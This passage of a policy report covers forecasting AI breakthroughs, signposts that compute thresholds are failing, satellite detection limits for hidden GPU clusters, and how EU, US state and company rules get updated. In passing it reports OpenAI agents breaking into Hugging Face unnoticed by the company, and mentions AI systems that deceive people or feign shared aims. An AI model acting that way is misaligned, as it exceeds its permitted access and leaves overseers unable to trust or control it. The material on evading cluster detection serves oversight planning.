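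Judging cause and effect is even harder. If governments tend to lower thresholds when they are already worried, dangerous models might be more common after a reduction even if the reduction helps. FRI is testing AI systems on causal questions with Freeciv, a free strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. This lets them test whether a system can tell correlation from cause, but skill at Freeciv may not carry over to AI policy.

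Human and AI forecasters have both predicted AI progress poorly. Alexander notes that this summer the best of both groups gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and AI solved one in November.

### Continuous monitoring

At $8 per AI forecast, a government office could ask the same 200 questions every week for about $83,000 a year. Superforecasters may charge tens of thousands of dollars for a single question and take weeks to answer it. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows what a public version could look like. It presents forecasts from three AI companies' models alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community, with the models' reasoning and a record of which questions have been settled.

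Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, considered how intelligence agencies could use AI for this kind of work. They found AI promising for tracking known signs of conflict more accurately and for working out possible consequences immediately after a shock. They were more doubtful about predicting the shock itself, because such events are rare and the historical data are patchy. Forecasting systems have improved greatly since their report, but they still have few past wars or AI breakthroughs to learn from.

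An office that relied on AI forecasters could mistake agreement among many systems for independent confirmation, although the systems may rely on the same few underlying models and news sources. Adding more systems doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In the summer Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten. Small changes in low probabilities are also hard to interpret. When Astral Codex Ten asked about a verified treaty between America and China to slow down AI, one system answered 1% and another 2.2%. If an office saw its estimate of a breakthrough rise from 1% to 2.2%, it would need to know whether repeating the question normally produces that much variation.

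Most forecasting systems also tend to predict that things will stay the same. Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots include the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Like trend extrapolation, this advice works well except when something is about to change.

### Which methods have support

The table gives a judgement of the evidence for each method, with rare technical breaks considered separately from ordinary questions.

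| Method | Short, well-defined questions | Rare breaks |
|---|---|---|
| ACH | Little or no benefit | Untested |
| Brief training in probability | Moderate benefit | Untested |
| Correcting totals and averaging estimates | Large benefit | Plausible, but untested |
| Making forecasts more extreme | Helps if forecasters are underconfident | Could hide a correct warning |
| Superforecasters and teams | Strong support | Too few cases to judge |
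| AI forecasters | About as good as the best people | Too few cases to judge |
| Extending trends | Good support | Fails by design |
| Searching papers and patents | Can predict which terms will spread | May speed up recognition after publication |

The best-supported advice for officials forecasting rare breakthroughs is to start from a base rate, check that the probabilities of separate scenarios add up sensibly, and average several independent estimates. These steps may improve estimates of how likely it is that some breakthrough will occur in the next few years, but they can't predict which one it will be or when it will come.

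AI might allow a better test. Researchers could train a model only on text from before June 2017, when the Transformer paper appeared, then give it that paper and a thousand others from the same year and ask which would matter most. They could repeat this for breakthroughs in other fields, which would provide many more cases, and count both false alarms and successes. They would have to keep all later text out of the training data, because it could reveal which papers succeeded.

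## Building warning indicators for AI

Better forecasting can improve estimates of how likely a breakthrough is, but it won't show officials which rules the breakthrough would undermine. They can also write down what each rule assumes and decide in advance what evidence would show that an assumption is failing.

### Assumption-based planning

In the late 1980s the US Army was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead, mostly by extending current trends. Researchers at RAND thought trends a poor guide to such an uncertain future, and Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) set out an alternative in *Assumption-Based Planning*. Planners start with the plan they already have and work through five steps:

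1. List the plan's assumptions, including those nobody has written down.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both essential and vulnerable. An assumption is essential if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and vulnerable if a plausible event within the planning period could make it false.
3. Choose signposts, events or measurements that would show an assumption weakening.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
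5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. The first condition is usually harder to meet. In one Army scenario, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Neither one UN intervention nor seven in a row would prove that this was happening. Each would be a "corroborating instance", and planners would have to judge how many were enough.

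The oil company Shell used signposts of this kind in the early 1980s, when it was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment depended on gas prices staying high. European countries informally limited Soviet supplies to 35% of their oil and gas markets, and better relations with Moscow could end the limit and lower the price. Shell's planners therefore listed politicians and economists whose rise would suggest Soviet reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Meanwhile, the company worked to make the platform cheaper and avoided buying oil fields at high prices. When prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

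Such stories are weak evidence for the method, because companies rarely publicise the signposts that misled them. Dewar and his co-authors concede that nothing in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives a more modest example. In late 2000, a manufacturer's head of planning was startled to learn that the company's plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn, so it was only partly prepared, though the downturn was not a complete surprise.

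Planners using the method also examine assumptions one at a time. Five assumptions that could each fail in one way could fail in 31 combinations, and Dewar and colleagues advise planners to ignore the combinations unless one clearly needs special attention. For AI, the combination of better data, distillation and cheaper chips probably needs that attention.

### How small a cluster can hide

MIRI's proposed treaty depends on the assumption that dangerous training needs large, visible clusters, because inspectors would have to find undeclared training. The laws in California and New York depend on it less because they rely on developers to report themselves, but if it proved false, officials there would still struggle to catch a developer who didn't report.

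The assumption can fail in two main ways. A more efficient method could reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, or a developer could use just as much compute but spread it over many small sites. Barnett notes that both leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on efficient training across sites.

To choose a signpost, officials need to know how large a cluster can be before outsiders notice it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines this, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit. The last column of the table is a separate calculation, which assumes that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and that a training run achieves 40% of that for 100 days.

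| H100s | Power | What an outsider could see | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers too large for the building | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3.5 × 10^23 |

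Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, but detection becomes much harder below that. The figure comes from one public analysis, in which a program found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more, but a cluster whose owner deliberately hides it may be harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

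A cluster of 1,000 H100s could therefore go unnoticed by satellites and still reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's treaty would prohibit training, in about a month. The assumption that satellites would detect a cluster large enough to break that rule is already false. The treaty relies instead on tracking chips, and would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s.

The assumption still holds for a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP, since 1,000 chips would need about eight years. It would fail if the requirement fell about 30-fold, to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even without a breakthrough, ordinary progress would achieve this in about three years if the requirement falls threefold a year, or a year and a half if it falls tenfold. The main signpost for officials would be evidence that someone could match a named dangerous model with less than 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

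By the time anyone demonstrates that, however, the assumption has failed. Officials also need signposts that appear earlier.

### Six possible signposts

The ratings in this table are judgements. Lead time is the time from the signal until a small, hidden cluster could train a dangerous model.

| Signpost | Lead time | Could a developer hide it? | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steeper scaling slope in a new architecture | Possibly years | Easily, unless academics find it | Very common |
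| Sudden secrecy about a line of research | Possibly a year or more | Partly | Very common |
| Independent replication at larger scale | Months to years | Partly, because it takes many chips | Uncommon |
| Capability well above what a model's compute predicts | Months or none | Easily, by keeping the compute secret | Common |
| Adoption by several leading developers | Months or none | Easily, if they don't publish their designs | Uncommon |
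| Falling cost at fixed capability | Years for a trend, none for a jump | Prices no, training compute yes | Common |

The earliest signposts are the least reliable. Grabo found that evidence of a military attack often becomes less clear as the attack approaches, but evidence about a training method should become clearer as more people try it, at least while they publish their results.

**A steeper scaling slope.** Small tests can miss a gain that grows with scale. A workable indicator would be a gain over a well-tuned version of the standard design that increases across at least three training budgets, each ten times the last. Errors in measuring the slope will still produce many false alarms. The indicator also misses methods that help small training runs most. Such a method would do more to undermine this assumption, so officials should also watch for an unusually large gain at small scale.

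**Sudden secrecy.** In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Silence is less informative in AI because companies already keep most of their methods secret. Researchers' movements may reveal more. Barnett points out that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. But if several specialists leave a field together, they may only be founding a company. Secrecy, like the rumours before the cryptography disclosures of December 2026, can show that something has happened without showing what.

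Independent replication at larger scale is probably the best single warning indicator. If a second team finds the same gain in an experiment that uses ten times the compute, that rules out many errors in the original experiment, as well as methods that work only in small models. The replication is also harder to hide than the original idea because it takes more compute. But nobody has to publish a replication, and companies with enough chips have little reason to confirm a rival's method in public. A government could pay for the replication instead.

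One warning sign is a model that scores far above what its training compute predicts. Analysts can find such models by plotting scores against training compute and fitting a line. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a combined index that could supply the scores. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Training compute figures are harder to get because developers often keep them secret.

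This signpost would have produced an alarm in 2025. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more effort into the later training of a smaller model. The drop in compute was real, but it did not mean that a small hidden cluster could train a model like GPT-5. Test scores can also be misleading. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options on the MMLU exam 57% of the time, a sign that it may have seen the questions in training. An official should repeat the comparison on private tests and find out whether the model learned from a larger one's output. If it did, a small cluster could copy the capability from a larger model but perhaps could not develop it without one.

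**Adoption by several leading developers** suggests that a new method works, because companies usually test a method thoroughly before using it in an expensive training run. But they may adopt it because it makes a model cheaper to run, which doesn't affect the training compute a small group needs. By the time adoption is visible, a small group may also be using the method.

**The compute needed for a fixed capability** is the most direct measure of steady progress, and officials should watch for a break in its trend as well as the fall itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that, at the upper end of current estimates, models could need 10 to 100 times less compute for the same capabilities by 2030. That range fits a two- to threefold fall each year. At sixfold a year, the top of the report's range, the compute needed would fall about 1,300-fold in four years. A hundredfold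 fall by 2030 would therefore not be surprising. Prices are easier to observe than training compute, but they also fall because of competition and cheaper chips.

None of the six covers training spread over many small sites. For that, officials would need to track the largest model anyone has trained across ordinary internet connections and how much efficiency the developer lost by doing so.

### How much an alarm should change the estimate

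Every number in this example is invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that researchers have found a method that would let a hidden cluster train a dangerous model. If they have, a certain signpost appears 60% of the time. If they haven't, it still appears 10% of the time. Bayes' theorem gives the probability after the signpost appears:

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.030 / 0.125 = 24%

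The alarm raises the estimated probability of a breakthrough almost fivefold, to 24%, but the alarm is still probably false because breakthroughs are rare. A second, independent signpost of the same quality would raise the probability to about 65%.

In practice, signposts are rarely independent. Two of them may rely on the same test, whose answers have leaked, or on the same exaggerated paper. Suppose the first signpost has raised the probability of a breakthrough to 24%, and the second then follows 80% of the time if the breakthrough is real and 50% of the time if it isn't. Seeing the second raises the probability only to 34%. If the second merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 24%.

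The absence of a signpost is also evidence. The last two rows of the table assume that an office watches six independent signposts of equal quality.

| Evidence | Probability of a breakthrough |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One alarm | 24% |
| Two independent alarms | 65% |
| Two partly dependent alarms | 34% |
| Two alarms, with four signposts silent | 7% |
| Three alarms, with three signposts silent | 50% |

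An office that counted the two signposts that appeared but ignored the four that did not would estimate a 65% chance that the breakthrough is real, when it should estimate 7%. In practice, the missing signposts are weaker evidence than this calculation assumes, because a late signpost such as adoption would not have appeared yet even if the breakthrough were real. Officials should therefore estimate how likely each signpost is to appear at each stage.

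Watching more signposts also produces more false alarms. With six signposts, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without a breakthrough is 47%. Nobody knows the true hit and false-alarm rates for AI. Researchers could estimate the false-alarm rates by applying each signpost to several years of old papers and models, but they would have very few breakthroughs from which to estimate the hit rates.

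### How sure officials need to be

The probability needed to justify an action depends on how much would be lost if the alarm were false. The rule for issuing warnings also applies to other actions. Acting is worthwhile on average when the probability is above F / (F + L), where F is the loss from a false alarm and L is the loss the action would prevent. The ratios here are also invented.

| Response | L compared with F | Act above |
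|---|---|---|
| Pay for a larger replication | 50 times | 2% |
| Require reports from smaller clusters | 4 times | 20% |
| Ban unmonitored training runs | Equal | 50% |

Given these numbers, officials should fund experiments before any alarm, require reports after one, and impose the ban after two independent alarms. Two partly dependent alarms would not justify the ban.

People disagree about the ratios even when they agree about the probability. Sarma and colleagues describe the usual argument for caution, which is that being unprepared could be disastrous while preparing too early wastes only some effort. They reply that early rules do harm that is hard to see. Such rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hamper defensive uses of AI and discourage research, a loss that nobody will measure. Taken to extremes, the argument for caution could justify almost any spending.

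Dewar and colleagues suggest asking, for each action, whether there will be a warning before the assumption fails and, if so, whether it will leave enough time to carry out the action. If both answers are yes, the action can wait. If there will be no warning, it can wait only if officials could complete it quickly after the failure.

Paying for a replication takes months, so it can wait for an early sign. Chip tracking probably has to start sooner, because manufacturers would have to build it in before sale. Barnett wants new AI chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that report their location. He also wants governments to discourage direct sales to small buyers and have them rent computing power in large data centres instead. Both measures are shaping actions, since they help keep training in large, visible clusters. A hedging action would be to prepare a limit on the memory of unmonitored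 clusters, in case training across small sites improves.

The two questions therefore support Barnett's case for acting early on measures that are slow to introduce, such as chip tracking. His case is weaker for measures that officials can introduce within weeks, because an unreliable warning may still come in time.

### The dispute over automatic tripwires

Sarma and colleagues propose indicators for AI progress as a whole:

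| Domain | What to monitor |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that a model can't pass by memorising |
| R&D automation | The share of AI research and engineering that AI does |
| Economic utility | Productivity gains, and how widely businesses use AI beyond trials |
| Compute investment | The cost of training runs, and whether more compute still brings more capability |
| Sensitive capabilities | Results of national-security tests, including cyber and biological ones |

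These indicators would help officials judge how fast AI is advancing, but none directly measures how little compute a capability needs. The RAND team rates trends in compute and capital investment among the most robust signals of progress. Both trends could continue unchanged even if a small team developed a method that needed little compute or capital.

The team warns against treating the indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically. The team thinks that thresholds are hard to choose in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. The team still wants explicit triggers for reassessing a plan, such as AI completing several-week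 software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

Karnofsky (2024) argues for firmer triggers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Under such a commitment, a developer or regulator promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and that development will pause if they aren't ready. People who disagree about when the capability will arrive can still agree on the promise, because those who think it is far off expect to do little more than run tests. The promise also gives testers a clear question to answer and security teams a target to prepare for. Because tests are imperfect, Karnofsky would trigger the protections earlier, when a model comes close to the capability.

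*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, looks at the same history as the RAND team and reaches the opposite conclusion. It imagines triggers someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive people or only pretends to share their aims. It argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them, so developers should pause. On this view, the lack of a response shows why people need to commit in advance. But a crossed threshold can also turn out to have been a poor measure of danger, as with passing an exam. If the trigger is written down, officials at least have to explain whether the danger is real or the measure was poor.

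*Proactive If-Then Safety Cases* disputes another objection, that such plans can only react to events. A rule that waits for proof that terrorists needed AI to build a biological weapon is reactive, but officials can choose an earlier trigger.

Organisations can also abandon their own commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped many earlier promises, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. It argued that, with competitors pressing ahead, following that principle blindly would not make the world safer. Karnofsky (2026) defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated it as a matter of trust and asked whether the company had broken its word. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI concluded that being honest about constraints is better than retaining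 commitments a company won't follow, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

Companies' triggers are also hard to compare. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that OpenAI's trigger for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm it could cause. The same model could cross one and not the other. The paper proposes common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit. For automated AI research, the trigger would be a break in the overall rate of progress. Analysts would establish the normal trend and check whether a new model departs from it. This trigger is fairly objective, but it can't give a warning until progress has sped up.

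Much of the dispute disappears if a signpost automatically triggers a review instead of restrictions. A rule could require an office to pay for a replication and state in writing, within 60 days, whether the assumption still holds. The RAND team's objections apply mainly to automatic restrictions. With six signposts of the hypothetical quality, false alarms could trigger such restrictions nearly every other year. A compulsory review is still weaker than what Karnofsky originally wanted, because leaders could read it and do nothing, as they have often done with accurate intelligence.

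### Who monitors AI in late 2026

Several organisations already collect some of this evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models, and the British institute has tried out arrangements for testing them before release. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete on its own. Epoch AI tracks chips, data centres and algorithmic progress, and looks for public traces of automated research. It found that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool merged very demanding code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. Intelligence agencies can look for hidden facilities and secret foreign programmes, though outsiders can't tell how well they do this.

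None of this amounts to a warning system for compute thresholds. Sarma and colleagues say the field still lacks real-time indicators of rapid gains in capability, and that independent testers don't have the resources to keep up with developers. The gaps in the data are just as serious:

- **Training compute and failed experiments.** Outsiders need both to interpret a surprisingly good model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists training efficiency, inference methods and new architectures as areas with limited data.
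- **Automation inside companies.** The best evidence is in their code records and research logs. Each company has a commercial reason not to share these alone, so the RAND team suggests a common format and possibly a trusted consortium.
- **The location of chips.** Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it has traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but would still leave around a million unaccounted for.
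- **Models below the thresholds.** A developer who trained a dangerous model with a thirtieth of the compute in California's and New York's thresholds would not have to report it to either state.

Someone also has to put the evidence together. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion piece by the head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a weekly council of AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. The council would discuss incidents and new capabilities, consider the most dangerous plausible explanation, and report to one White House official who could order tests or an emergency response. According to the article, OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so even a cooperative company may not know what to report.

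A weekly meeting would suit detecting secret discoveries at the largest companies, where much of the missing evidence is. It would be less likely to detect a small group with a thousand chips and a better algorithm, because nobody from that group would attend. The council would have to learn about the group from published research, chip records or intelligence.

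## How laws and company policies can be updated after a shift

A warning that a compute threshold is failing is useful only if somebody can change the rule in time. The European Union gave its officials the power to do this. California and New York left such changes mostly to their legislatures. Companies can rewrite their safety policies whenever they like.

### Changing the European threshold

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the 10^25 threshold when technological changes, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make that necessary. A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts itself, under powers given by an existing law. Once the Commission adopts one, Parliament and the national governments have three months to object, and either can extend this to six.

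The threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026, though many people had asked for a change. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. That November, the technology lobby group CCIA complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise an "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review among the priorities for 2026. But in April the Commission still hadn't committed itself, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

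France, Germany and the lobbyists wanted the EU AI Act's compute threshold raised, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, which could justify a change in either direction. An official who wanted to lower it after a breakthrough would therefore have the legal power to do so but might have few allies.

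Procedure doesn't explain the delay, because the EU amended the Act itself in under eight months, from a proposal in November 2025 to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July. The original Act had taken more than three years. The amendment faced a deadline, because some of the duties it postponed were about to begin.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of users. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts can prompt a designation by issuing a formal alert, which needs a simple majority. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), applications opened in June 2025 and the Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.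 The same internal note listed updated criteria for systemic risk among the items that could wait.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model this way yet. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

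### Changing the American thresholds

The Department of Technology, which carries out California's yearly reviews, can only recommend changes to the legislature. If its first report arrives on 1 January 2027, lawmakers could pass a bill by that September, and an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028. An urgent bill can take effect at once but needs a two-thirds majority.

New York's act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that must report annually. The 10^26 definition is part of the statute, so changing it would probably also take a new law. A new law can pass quickly when politicians agree. The governor signed the rewritten act about three months after the original.

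| Route | Who decides | Likely time | Used by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | Drafting, then three to six months | No |
| EU designation of one model | Commission | Depends on the case | Apparently not |
| Amending the EU Act | Parliament and governments | Eight months to three years | Yes, but 10^25 stayed |
| California review and bill | Legislature | About a year after the review | First review due by 1 January 2027 |
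| New York amendment | Legislature and governor | Three months at best | Yes, but 10^26 stayed |

If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, it takes about two years to fall tenfold, and most of these ways of updating the rules could be completed in that time. But DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months, which is less time than nearly all of them take. Only designating a specific model is both quick and able to target a single surprising model, and it depends on someone noticing the model.

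### What each alternative still assumes

Officials who keep compute as the metric have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, recommend raising it to 10^26. They wrote the study for the Commission's research centre but don't speak for the Commission. They think a threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 would leave the regulator assessing many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The number of models above 10^25 was uncertain, and their own forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

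American officials made a similar choice when they raised the limits on computer exports to match what they could still control, but the danger did not change. Erben and colleagues answer that the Commission can designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort.

**A lower threshold**, such as MIRI's proposed ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, works only if dangerous training still takes more compute than the harmless training people want to do. The objections are that it burdens universities and start-ups, and that each gain in efficiency forces another reduction. Barnett accepts that the threshold can't be lowered forever, so his plan also restricts research.

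**A relative threshold** moves with the frontier, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. It is based on the assumption that the danger lies in the models closest to the frontier. Erben and colleagues object that developers couldn't plan around a changing threshold, that leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose, and that it doesn't account for better algorithms.

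If a compute threshold is set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute and rises with it, new capabilities would fall below the threshold sooner than if it were fixed. Training compute at the frontier has grown four- to fivefold a year. If the threshold rises 4.5-fold a year while the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold, the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed grows 13.5-fold a year. A capability that first appears in the largest model would then fall below the threshold in about 11 months, compared with 25 months if the threshold had stayed fixed at a tenth of that model's compute. A defender of the rising threshold can reply that regulators would still see the capability when it first appeared, and could use those 11 months to prepare for its spread.

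Someone also has to decide when to review the threshold. The study's summary suggests reviews twice a year, but its main text leans towards an expert office that continuously assesses the evidence and can make emergency changes after a breakthrough. Such an office would need many skilled staff, and its changes could affect developers in the middle of a training run. To reduce that risk, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect to set future thresholds.

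**Capability tests** check directly for dangerous abilities, so a change in training methods doesn't make them obsolete. But they come after training, and they depend on officials knowing which models to test and on the tests revealing what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* warns that a larger model may have new abilities that evaluations don't detect. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk.

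Proposals to test models usually keep a compute filter, so that regulators don't have to examine thousands of models. But the filter would still miss capable models trained with little compute. Regulators could partly address this by investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Erben and colleagues recommend this as a way to catch false reporting, and it would also catch efficient new methods.

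**Rules for companies** cover a developer because of its size or spending, regardless of how it trained a particular model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for this approach and suggests spending on AI research as a possible trigger. Such a rule would reach heavy inference, distillation and models that a company uses only internally. It depends on dangerous work happening in rich companies, so it would miss a small group with a better algorithm. Supporters can answer that the largest developers will probably find most dangerous capabilities first. That has been true so far, but it is least certain after a paradigm shift. California's $500 million revenue test doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only to companies that have already passed the training threshold of 10^26 operations.

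**Research restrictions** are meant to prevent breakthroughs that would undermine compute-based rules. Under MIRI's proposal, states would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes it easier to spread training over many sites. Barnett thinks some such restriction would be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. Inspectors could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

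This assumes that governments can find the research. Barnett lists several ways they could fail. Researchers might move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres might also keep them out of its secret laboratories. If AI systems could do the research themselves, interviewing people would be much less useful. He replies that few people can currently advance the frontier, which makes a secret programme harder to staff. Centrifuge designs stayed secret for roughly the same reason, because the group working on them was kept small, until one insider copied them. Even with better enforcement, restricting the research would hold back efforts to make useful AI cheaper, because they rely on many of the same methods.

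DeepSeek's R1 is a useful test of these designs. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of its training compute went into the later stages, which would put the total at around 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest publicly known training runs in January 2025 used around 4 or 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Design | Would it have covered R1? |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^26 or 10^25 | No |
| Fixed threshold of 10^24 | Yes, before training |
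| A tenth of the largest known run | Borderline |
| Capability tests | Yes, if someone chose to test it |
| Company revenue above $500 million | Probably not |
| Research restrictions | Only if China had joined and enforced them |

R1 wasn't a catastrophe, so a rule isn't obviously better for having covered it. But the next surprising model could have the same profile, and only the 10^24 threshold would have given officials notice without relying on anyone's cooperation in choosing what to test. It would also have covered many harmless models.

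### How companies decided when to test

Regulators have avoided using effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in training methods, because they can't measure it from outside the companies. Several companies, which could measure it at least roughly, based their first safety policies on it.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required tests for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute had grown fourfold during training, and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) required them after a twofold increase or a "major algorithmic breakthrough". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

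Suppose a company last tested a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Its next model uses 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and methods that are four times as efficient, so its effective compute is 6.4 times as high. All three policies would require new tests. If they were based on ordinary compute instead, the increase would be only 60%, too small to trigger any of them.

The weak point was how effective compute was measured. Anthropic estimated it partly from how far a model's prediction error had fallen, but training a model to reason can make it much more capable without changing that error much. The time limit was a useful backstop because it didn't depend on a theory of where progress comes from. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval from three months to six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

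Later versions rely much less on these multiples. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 applies to any new or updated system that could plausibly reach one of its capability thresholds. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company added reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. In its 2025 versions, Google DeepMind promises regular evaluations without naming a multiple. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months.

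These triggers should work better under a new paradigm, since a review before internal use happens however the model got its abilities. They are also harder to check, because the company decides what counts as "a plausible chance", whereas an outsider with the right data could have worked out whether effective compute had quadrupled. Companies can update their policies much faster than a parliament can amend a law, but they can also drop a promise just as fast.

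### Choosing the response in advance

Water engineers have a similar problem. A dike that is high enough today may be too low in 2080, and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot et al., 2013) describes a way to plan for this, with the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as a test case.

Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal. They define this tipping point by a condition, such as a certain rise in sea level, because the date depends on which forecast turns out to be right. They then map which measures could follow each one and which early choices would rule out later ones. For example, houses built beside a river could prevent it from being widened later. Finally, they choose signposts to monitor and set a trigger for each switch, early enough to finish the next measure before the old one fails.

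This illustrative version for AI uses a named dangerous model as the reference.

| Rule in use | It stops working when someone matches the model with | Response prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Reports above 10^26 FLOP | Less than 10^26 | The regulator lowers the threshold under powers it already has |
| Reports above 10^25 FLOP | Less than 3.5 × 10^24, within reach of a hidden cluster | Registration of smaller clusters, and rules based on company spending |
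| Any rule on training | One consumer chip | Controls on dangerous materials, and stronger defences |

The European Commission has the legal power to make the first response, but the Act doesn't specify an event that would oblige it to do so. No agency in California or New York has that power, but the state legislatures could pass laws now that authorise an agency to lower the threshold once an independent laboratory confirms a match. Legislators who disagree about when that will happen could still vote for such a law.

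The sea rises slowly and a gauge measures it, so engineers reach the tipping points in order. But a hundredfold gain in efficiency would cut the compute requirement from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP and skip the second row. Officials would therefore have to prepare the later responses at the same time as the first, and some of them take years. If manufacturers sell millions of chips without a way to track them, registering small clusters will be much harder when the signpost appears.

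### Standards that engineers can replace

Cryptographers expect their methods to fail eventually, so they design systems with what they call cryptographic agility, the ability to replace a broken method without redesigning the rest of the system. For example, when a browser connects to a website, the two choose an encryption method they both support. Engineers can retire a broken method by removing it from the list of supported methods.

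The American standards agency NIST also develops replacements early. In 2016, when a machine that could break ordinary encryption was still a long way off, it asked for methods that could resist quantum computers. It published the first standards in 2024 and chose a backup for its main key-exchange method in 2025. The backup uses different mathematics, so one discovery is unlikely to break both.

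That work proved useful in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The standards were written for a threat other than AI, but they were ready, so the companies could switch to them earlier than planned. The plan still applied because it dealt with what would happen if the old methods failed, whatever the cause.

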